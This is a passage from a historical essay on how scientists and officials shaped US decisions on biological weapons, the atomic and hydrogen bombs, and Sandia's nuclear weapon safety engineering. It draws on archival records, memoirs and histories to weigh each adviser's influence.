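Kissinger summarised the argument that lethal germ weapons were a poor means of retaliation, because it would take time to detect an attack, strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill, and that the United States had nuclear weapons anyway. Vannoy answered that a strict nuclear arms treaty might one day leave the country facing a strong Soviet germ capability with nothing to match it.

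He described using incapacitants to attack an island. The defenders would develop a high fever within two to four days, and it would last a week or ten days. Vannoy acknowledged that some children, elderly people and sick people would probably die. Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's office, objected that there was little data on how well the weapons would work even in that scenario.

Vannoy also mentioned that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological weapons. This must have made the Chiefs' case harder to win, since they were mainly defending the right to have an arsenal. Meselson thinks they disliked giving up anything at all and would have considered even a trivial ban a bad precedent.

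The Chiefs won a concession on research. Vannoy argued that nobody could test a defence without a weapon to test it against, and Kissinger accepted that a serious defensive programme would need some offensive work. Nixon's eventual order allowed that work.

### How separating germs from gas changed the options

In 1969 officials usually spoke of chemical and biological warfare, or "CBW", as a single subject. The draft study for the October meeting divided it into eleven issues. Kissinger had them regrouped into three: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the use of tear gas and herbicides. The last group included whether to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a treaty against using gas or germs in war that the United States had already signed.

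This regrouping can change what a president decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping biological weapons is worth 1 point to him and the goodwill from giving them up is worth 4. Keeping chemical weapons, which his generals want for a war in Europe, is worth 6, and the goodwill from giving them up is worth 2. If he has to treat them as a package, keeping both scores 1 + 6 = 7 and giving up both scores 4 + 2 = 6, so he keeps both, although he would rather give up the biological weapons. If he can decide on each separately, he gives up the biological weapons and keeps the chemical ones, for a score of 4 + 6 = 10.

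The president has the same preferences in both cases, so nobody has had to persuade him of anything. But if keeping germ weapons were worth 5 to him, he would keep them under either list of options. Whoever writes the list can therefore help a president act on a preference he already has, with much less influence if he doesn't have it.

Treating biological weapons separately from chemical weapons also reduced the number of opponents. Officers who wanted to keep nerve gas in Germany no longer had to defend anthrax as well. The government could also decide on biological weapons without deciding on tear gas in Vietnam, where American forces were using around 100 tons of it a month.

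Laird's claim to the idea of separating chemical from biological weapons is better documented than that of any junior adviser. In the summer of 1969 he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two different programmes together, according to the Office of the Historian. The final options paper, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), opens with a request to keep the distinctions between the weapons "clearly in mind". Guhin and his colleagues then had to turn the principle into options the president could choose between.

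### Nixon's decision

By the time the full NSC met on 18 November, the Joint Chiefs were isolated. The day before, Spiers had advised the Secretary of State to support Laird, who wanted a programme for defence and for guarding against technological surprise. This put the State Department and the civilian head of the Pentagon on the same side. Guhin remembers the chairman of the Joint Chiefs opposing the change at the meeting, but says the real work had been done beforehand.

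The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records Nixon's decisions. Its first point ends the use of the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare). Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and supported a British draft treaty to ban them. He also promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but kept the chemical stocks for retaliation. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

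Meselson telephoned Kissinger that evening and asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, and added that doing things quietly had made it hard for anyone to mobilise objections. The notes of the call, in the same archive file as Slater's letter, are probably the best contemporary evidence of Meselson's influence. But Kissinger had a reason to be kind, because Meselson was talking to the newspapers at the time and Kissinger complained in the same call that liberals criticised the White House for not going further.

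### Toxins and the president's credibility

The announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Nixon had just given them up if they counted as biological weapons, but if they counted as chemical weapons, the army could keep its 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another bacterial toxin that makes people violently ill. Of these two toxins, the Chiefs considered only the second worth developing.

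In January 1970, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?* He argued that nerve gas was better than toxins in almost every military respect. It acts quickly and passes through the skin, so enemy soldiers have to wear clumsy protective suits, while a mask is enough to stop a toxin. He also argued that a toxin programme would keep Fort Detrick secret, so other countries would doubt that the United States had really ended its biological weapons programme. It would also damage the president's credibility, a point he made with a line borrowed from a Washington Post editorial, that Nixon could hardly have renounced typhoid "only to embrace botulism".

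Guhin summarised the paper for a meeting between Kissinger and Meselson on 11 February. He suggested that Kissinger ask Meselson how he would draw a lasting line between toxins and other chemicals, a fair question that the paper largely did not address.

According to Meselson's account to Statecraft, Nixon was in Florida with a sheet of three options. The Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, the State Department wanted to ban them all, and Kissinger recommended Laird's compromise, a ban on toxins extracted from organisms but not on those that chemists synthesised. Nixon chose the complete ban. Meselson said Kissinger later told him that only the section on credibility in Meselson's paper had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

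This is a second-hand story told more than fifty years later, and Meselson's memory is not perfect. He now describes himself and Kissinger as good friends at Harvard, but the day after the 1969 announcement he wrote to Kissinger that he did not know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived. Guhin also gives a different explanation. He recalls that Pentagon officials tried to get around the spirit of Nixon's first decision, ignored the NSC staff's warning that this was crazy, and forced a second review in which they lost more than they would have otherwise.

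Both accounts could be true. The complete ban would have been an option on the sheet even without Meselson, because the State Department supported it, but he gave Nixon a political reason to choose it over the recommendation of Nixon's own adviser. It probably helped that toxins mattered so little to Nixon. Guhin thinks secondary issues generally got a more open process and clearer decisions than the big ones, which Nixon and Kissinger kept to themselves.

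### Whether it would have happened anyway

The weapons' doubtful military value explains much of the decision to end the programme. Nobody at the October meeting described a likely war in which the United States would need biological weapons, and the president's science advisers, the State Department and Laird all thought the country could do without them.

Jonathan Tucker, who wrote *A Farewell to Germs*, a history of the decision, doubts that this is the whole explanation. In *Biological warfare*, a book review for Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. He finds it more plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to mislead those countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort.

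The October minutes support Tucker to some extent. Vannoy called germ weapons highly effective against civilians, and everyone agreed that a country could acquire them before it could acquire nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, because a weapon that works poorly on a battlefield but is deadly in a city would be very useful to a country without hydrogen bombs and add little for a country that has them. Meselson had been making the second argument in Washington since 1963. If it convinced Kissinger, Meselson may have influenced the decision, though Kissinger could easily have thought of it himself.

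The Vietnam War better explains the timing. Tucker notes that the United States faced intense criticism for using herbicides there, and both Laird and Kissinger cited public criticism as a reason for the review. After the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could never have achieved it. But the protests were about chemicals, which Nixon kept using. Giving up biological weapons, which American forces were not using in Vietnam, was an easy way to look peaceful.

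Thousands of sheep died in March 1968 near Dugway, an army test site in Utah, which added to the public alarm. But the army had been testing nerve gas, so the accident was a stronger reason to restrict chemical weapons than to abandon biological ones.

Nixon would probably have given up lethal germ weapons even if Meselson had not been involved, because so many officials were already in favour. Meselson's effect on the toxin decision was probably larger. He may have mattered most before 1969, when he helped create the criticism that worried Laird, but that influence is the hardest to measure. Guhin seems more replaceable, because his superiors already wanted to separate the two kinds of weapon and another competent aide would probably have written similar options, perhaps more slowly.

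### Biopreparat

The British draft developed into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons but has no inspection system. Vannoy had warned in October 1969 that, without on-site inspections, the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether another country was producing germ weapons, and the CIA's representative had agreed.

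The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat worked on weapons to spread anthrax, plague and smallpox, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people.

Senior scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, knew what they were making and that a treaty forbade it. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and left for the United States in 1992, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* that a KGB officer told him about the treaty early in his career. The officer said that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. Many junior employees knew only their own task and a cover story.

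Meselson had predicted that if the United States renounced germ weapons, their advocates abroad could no longer use their usual argument that the other side was making them. Soviet officials kept using it, and they gained some support for it in 1975, when a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably one important motive for the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union did develop a capability that the United States could not match in kind, as Vannoy had feared, but never used it in a war.

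In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson considered their account plausible for years, until an investigation he led in the 1990s traced the deaths to the laboratory.

Meselson would have remained a Harvard professor if Kissinger had ignored his papers. Soviet scientists at Biopreparat who objected could lose their security clearances, their careers and perhaps their homes. Telling the public would have meant prison for revealing state secrets, and telling a foreign government was treason, punishable by death. They also had no independent newspaper or opposition senator to turn to. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a work trip to Paris in 1989. He told British intelligence about the programme, and in 1992, after pressure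 from Britain and the United States, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

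## Atomic scientists who opposed using the bomb and building the hydrogen bomb

Some of the physicists who worked on the first atomic bombs tried twice to restrain nuclear weapons and failed both times. In 1945, scientists in Chicago asked the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. In 1949, the government's senior atomic advisers recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times more powerful. Unlike Meselson in 1969, these scientists wanted a president to give up a weapon that other influential people badly wanted.

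### A report for the Secretary of War

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, told his staff about this conclusion. Seven of them, including the physicists James Franck and Leo Szilard, had written a reply by 11 June.

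*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union, helped considerably by spying, tested its first bomb four years later.

They tried to persuade both optimists and pessimists about international control. If countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, they argued, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement required, so the United States should first show the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, the United States should keep the bomb secret for longer and build up its lead before an arms race began. This second argument is a problem for their proposal, because it counts against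 a demonstration as well as an attack.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town, so he gave it to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read either document. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

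### Why the scientific panel disagreed

The Interim Committee had its own panel of four physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

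Compton and colleagues cared about what would happen after the war. They wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and they leaned towards the view that military use would improve international relations. Franck and colleagues expected military use to harm them. Both groups were guessing how foreign governments would react to an unprecedented event, and their expertise in physics was little help. Compton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

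They were also answering a committee that had already made its recommendation. Their advice supported what the leaders intended to do, so it could take effect without further effort.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed, urging President Roosevelt to take atomic bombs seriously. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum of his concerns to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman.

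In July, Szilard tried a petition. The first version, which the Atomic Archive reproduces in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened the petition to get more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed, including the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner, the director of the biology division, and many junior chemists and research assistants.

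Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, before the army stopped the petition there. It gathered no signatures at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller had brought it there to collect them, but he later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to interfere.

Szilard had to send the petition through official channels. According to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Compton passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

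Groves disliked Szilard and was already seeking evidence against him on 4 July 1945, when he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Szilard's fame largely protected him. The museum reports that few of the other signatories kept working in the weapons industry, either because they could not get security clearances or because they no longer wanted to do the work. Officials later sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", and recorded when many of them had left the project.

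The signatories' reservations about using the bomb were common at the laboratory. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported the views of 150 people there. Only 15% chose the most effective military use. Another 46% wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. The remaining 13% opposed any military use in the war. But a military demonstration in Japan could have meant bombing a naval base, so the largest group's views may have been closer to the scientific panel's than to Szilard's.

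### What Truman might have done with it

Even if Truman had read the petition, it might not have changed much. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which did not mention the atomic bomb, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have told himself he had already done most of what Szilard asked.

Truman may not even have understood what the target was. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that it would be "a purely military one". In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman sincerely and wrongly believed this. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, one plain sentence about who lived in the target cities might have affected Truman more than the petition,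 which did not describe the targets.

Stimson did change a decision by persuading Truman in person to remove Kyoto, the old capital, from the list of targets. Groves, who had wanted to bomb Kyoto, still called this interference almost twenty years later. Stimson's intervention spared Kyoto but did not reduce the number of bombs dropped.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Towards the end of 1944, it became clear that Germany had abandoned its effort. Rotblat felt he had no reason to stay and asked to return to Britain.

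Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, writes in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and that officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling colleagues why. In Hirschman's terms, he had exit without voice. The project could replace him, and colleagues who might have followed his example did not know why he had left.

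Rotblat's resignation mattered more later than it did at the time. He went into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing arms control in 1957. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Some of the scientists who stayed until the end of the war also became public critics. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear danger, essentially grew out of the group behind the Franck Report, and Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973.

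### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The five-member Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and one member, Lewis Strauss, pressed the others to consider a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb explodes by splitting heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse. Adding deuterium makes the explosion bigger, so in principle the bomb has no maximum size.

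The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee did recommend preparing to produce more material for atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But it also thought that only a test could show whether a design worked, and that a weapon able to devastate hundreds of square miles would inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians.

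Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never build the hydrogen bomb. They thought building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. They also thought that if the Soviets used one, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

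Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another physicist, wrote a minority annex in stronger moral language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their policy was more conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and they thought existing methods would probably detect a test by any country that broke it. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Commission, presumes that Fermi and Rabi would reluctantly have supported development if other countries had refused.

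### The campaign for the bomb

The committee's members agreed not to comment individually for a week, and not to discuss their results in public until the Commission approved. Fermi kept his word when Teller asked him about the report. Teller, who was not bound by the agreement, had already impressed a congressional delegation at Los Alamos. On 2 November he arrived in Washington to see Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee. McMahon told Teller that the report made him sick.

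Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory proposed a reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the bomb would probably need. His representative at the October meeting, Robert Serber, privately thought the Super as then conceived would never work and was glad he did not have to discuss it.

The commissioners split over the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, a memorandum to Truman, the chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), reported that he and two others opposed building it for now. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Lilienthal was exhausted and had just submitted his resignation.

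Two weeks later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) recommended starting work on the hydrogen bomb immediately and at the highest priority. He doubted that a "government of atheists" would give up a weapon on moral grounds, and he thought an American renunciation could easily leave the Soviet Union as the only country with the bomb. The commissioners had warned that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss corrected the number to many hundreds, based on later studies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable".

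Truman asked Lilienthal, the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense to advise him. According to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, the Defense Secretary sent the Joint Chiefs' views straight to Truman without going through the other two. Truman had already decided when the three met him on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* said only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

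Unlike Szilard, the General Advisory Committee had a formal role and got its report to the president. But it could only advise the Commission, which could only advise Truman. McMahon, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Secretary had their own ways to reach him, and after the Soviet test they could argue that delay was dangerous.

Strauss was right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and it was already working on one. This makes it less likely that American restraint would have prevented the race, but it does not refute the committee's other argument, that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Herbert York, who directed a nuclear weapons laboratory after the dispute, reviewed it in the 1970s and concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. Coffey thinks that convincing Truman would have made no real difference, because a Soviet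 hydrogen bomb would eventually have led to a crash American programme.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, using a design that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out after Truman's decision.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953, when Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past associations with Communists, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A board heard the case in the spring of 1954 and found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, who had also opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, dissented.

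Several of Oppenheimer's former colleagues defended him. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript, includes Fermi's testimony that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born". Rabi said that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, so officials who did not want his advice could stop asking for it. But Teller told the board that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more. Many physicists shunned Teller for years afterwards.

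Other advisers could conclude that the government might later treat their advice as evidence against them. But some dissenters later held senior advisory posts. Rabi, who had signed the more strongly worded annex, succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority annex, was Nixon's science adviser when Nixon gave up biological weapons. Oppenheimer was more vulnerable because he had Communist friends and relatives, had lied to security officers during the war, and had made an enemy of Strauss.

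It is hard to measure how much Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing discouraged other advisers from dissenting, because those who keep quiet rarely leave a record of it. In 2022 the US Energy Secretary voided the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been flawed.

### Belfield's argument about mistaken races

Szilard spent 1945 trying to stop the use of the atomic bomb, which he had helped start developing. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, thinks Szilard's role in starting that work deserves more attention. Belfield compares him with Ellsberg, who joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, in the late 1950s. At the time, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union had a large and growing lead in long-range missiles, known as the "missile gap".

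According to Belfield, both men wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and each believed that a totalitarian enemy was ahead in a race, but neither enemy was really racing. By supporting an American crash programme, they and others like them made the world less safe. Dangerous weapons arrived sooner, perhaps by a decade for the atomic bomb and about five years for the missiles. Belfield worries that people concerned about AI could make the same mistake.

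Their motives are hard to doubt. Ellsberg told a former adviser that he would gladly work at RAND without pay, and he did not join its generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He is an extreme example of the motivated worker Besley and Ghatak describe, who works harder for less money when the employer shares his mission.

It is also well established that Germany's bomb programme was weak. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, partly because a bomb would take too long to affect the war. Roosevelt had already approved the American effort in October 1941, so no spy could have told him of the German decision before he made his own. Szilard had good reason to be afraid in 1939, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join the American effort, given what they knew.

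The scientists had much less reason to continue after 1944. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist in 1939 thinks there is a 30% chance of a German bomb, which would do 100 units of harm, and that an American bomb would prevent half of that harm. The expected benefit of joining is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If speeding up nuclear weapons does 10 units of harm, joining is worthwhile. By late 1944 the chance of a German bomb is perhaps 2%, so the benefit has fallen to 1. Even if half the harm from speeding up nuclear weapons is already done, the remaining 5 units outweigh that benefit, and the physicist has good reason to leave.

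Rotblat thought his colleagues at Los Alamos had the same information he did. But Franck and his colleagues in Chicago wrote that they had feared German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Groves's secrecy rules limited what each scientist knew and may have kept some of them working out of fear for months longer than necessary.

The weakest claim is that these men sped up the weapons' development. More than two years passed between Szilard's letter and Roosevelt's approval, and in that time a British study that found a bomb feasible did a lot to persuade American officials. Ellsberg was even more replaceable. The United States was already testing a long-range missile in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test and a year before he arrived at RAND. Neither Ellsberg nor the missile gap started the American build-up, though the gap may have made it faster and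 larger.

The hydrogen bomb also shows that such fears are not always false. American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb, too. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and a co-author recommend, more modestly, that governments examine each claim of a race dispassionately. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not fit a country's actual security situation.

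Well-meaning people with access to decision-makers can still act on false beliefs. In 1939 Szilard got a warning to Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, a fear that turned out to be unfounded. In 1945 he was probably right about the coming arms race, but he could not reach Truman. If the RAND analysts had had more influence on Eisenhower, they would have made the missile build-up worse.

Ellsberg learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the United States had about forty. RAND's analysts were brilliant and argued bluntly with one another, but they all relied on the same secret estimates. The Army and Navy had disputed the high figures in the 1950s, and an analyst checking whether the missile gap was real could have started by asking them why.

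## Engineers who made US nuclear weapons safer against accidents

During the Cold War, American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons sometimes crashed or caught fire. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, found a way to make such accidents much less likely to cause a nuclear explosion. They built it into new weapons within a few years. Adding it to older weapons took far longer, because the armed forces already had them and mostly preferred to wait for replacements.

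Unlike the scientists who opposed using the atomic bomb and building the hydrogen bomb, these engineers accepted the country's nuclear policy. They wanted its weapons to explode only when the president ordered it.

### What could go wrong in a crash

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive around a core of plutonium or uranium. Its electrical system has to fire the detonators at almost exactly the same moment to cause a nuclear explosion. A crash or fire can set off some of the explosive, which scatters plutonium but should not cause a nuclear explosion. This happened at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. It would be worse if damaged wiring sent current through the weapon as though the crew had armed and dropped it.

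An accidental nuclear explosion may have come close to happening at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. The right wing of a B-52 bomber failed, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. Three of the eight crew members died. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how one bomb's parachute opened and it landed with little damage, while the other broke apart on impact. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that only a single switch, which stayed off, prevented a full nuclear explosion from one of the bombs.

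William Stevens, who ran Sandia's weapon safety department from 1968 to 1985, could not describe what investigators found in the bombs because of classification rules. But he does mention that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made them respond better to the accident, which the Air Force had not yet installed. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such modifications were installed on time, and thought there might still be none when he wrote.

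### The 1968 criteria

Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, worried about how people might read this. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the chance of an accidental explosion somewhere could be as high as

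*10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100*

No official could have defended that figure in public. On 14 March 1968, Walske issued clearer limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation before launch. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, it could be at most one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it could be at most one in a million per accident. For 10,000 warheads, the limit for normal conditions adds up to 1 in 100,000. For thirty accidents, the limit for abnormal conditions adds up to about 1 in 33,000.

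These limits covered failures inside the warhead but not stray electrical signals from the aircraft, and they applied only to future weapons. Walske also wrote that he did not expect them to increase costs or development times.

It was also very hard to show that a weapon met the safety requirements. Stevens's team tested a computer program on the wiring of a hypothetical electric stove, and found that even Sandia's fastest scientific computer could not work through all the ways it might fail. When the team then heated real circuit boards, the plastic that normally insulates the wires from each other charred and began to conduct electricity, so in a fire the current could flow almost anywhere, whatever the wiring diagram showed.

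### Strong links and weak links

By mid-1969 the team had a simpler idea, which was to put the parts needed to fire the detonators behind a barrier and let electricity through only at a sturdy switch called a strong link. The strong link blocks the current until it receives a unique signal, a particular pattern of electrical pulses that an accident is unlikely to produce. Many older bombs had a switch that worked on a steady 28-volt current, which a short circuit in an aircraft could easily supply.

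A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode, such as a device that stores energy for the detonators. Engineers place it inside the barrier and design it to fail permanently when it gets hot.

Suppose the weak link fails at 300°C and the strong link can withstand 600°C. With only a strong link, the weapon is safe until a fire reaches 600°C, when the switch may melt and let current through. With only a weak link, a short circuit at room temperature could set off the weapon, because the weak link would not have failed. With both, the strong link blocks stray current up to 600°C, and by then the weak link has failed and disabled the weapon. The two parts have to sit close together, or a fire at one end of the weapon could destroy the strong link while the weak link was still cool.

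Two safeguards that each fail in one accident in a thousand will both fail in one in a million, which is Walske's limit, as long as their failures are independent. They are not independent if the same blow or fire can defeat both safeguards. Stevens distrusted such calculations and wanted evidence from tests. He imagined putting the parts on a table, explaining how each would behave in an accident, and inviting sceptics to prove him wrong.

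The laboratories developed insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident, because strong and weak links do not stop a fire from setting off the ordinary explosive and scattering plutonium.

### A warning in writing

In 1966, Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, suggested switches that needed a unique signal. But in about 1967 he declined to approve publication of a report in which Tom Brumleve, a member of his own department, called for safety reforms. Reviewers had judged that the report's evidence did not support its conclusions.

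In September 1973 Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft needed urgent attention. His superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed, and in February 1974 they arranged a briefing for Sandia's top managers. Some were indifferent, and others objected that modifying old weapons would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace them anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy appealed to Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, who listened but offered no support.

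They then put their concerns in a letter from Fowler to Graves, dated 15 November 1974, which appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. The letter listed seven types of weapon to retire or modify and four to replace over the next decade. Until then, Sandia wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risk and aircraft to carry these weapons on alert only when national security absolutely required it.

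Fowler's letter had twelve numbered copies and a distribution list that included the directors of the other two weapons laboratories and Tom Cook, a Sandia vice president who had opposed the modifications. Officials can forget a briefing or remember it as less alarming than it was, but if one of these weapons had exploded by accident, the list would have shown investigators who had received the warning. Peurifoy later said that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because it destroyed "plausible deniability".

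The letter made it riskier for officials to do nothing, but they could protect themselves by ordering a study. According to Stevens, the response was mostly delay in the form of detailed safety studies. Graves and Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who was the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, visited the laboratory to see the charred circuit boards and reacted angrily. Stan Spray, who led the team that had developed the links, kept giving the "burned-board briefing", and about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990.

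### Cost, readiness and fifteen years of delay

The joint safety study that followed Fowler's letter lasted from 1975 to 1976. In September 1978, the Department of Energy, which had taken over the nuclear weapons programme, sent the Pentagon a modernisation plan. The department argued that if the government neglected safety, public concern could lead to restrictions on nuclear forces and weaken deterrence. This argument could appeal to people who cared mainly about military strength, as could Meselson's argument that germ weapons were too cheap.

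In March 1979 the Pentagon agreed with the goal but said it preferred to replace old weapons, and would modify them only if this did not interfere with producing new ones. By Stevens's count, it accepted two modifications, wanted to study ten weapon systems further and excluded 17. The government eventually modified three, and achieved the aims for six by retiring weapons early or changing where it kept them.

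| Weapon | Fowler's proposal in 1974 | Pentagon's reply in 1979 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B28FI bomb | Replace with the new B77 bomb | Modify, starting in fiscal year 1981 | First kits due in April 1983 |
| B61-1 bomb | Retire or modify | Rebuild with strong links and insensitive explosive, starting in fiscal year 1983 | Rebuilt as the B61-7, with a final design report in 1985 |
| SRAM-A missile | Retire or modify | Wait for further studies | Off alert in June 1990 |

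The Pentagon's preference for replacement was reasonable if replacements arrived on time, since factories had limited capacity. But the government had already cancelled the B77 bomb in December 1977 because it cost too much. Livermore, a rival weapons laboratory, blamed the new safety system for the cost, though later reviews attributed it mainly to the number of new technologies in the bomb.

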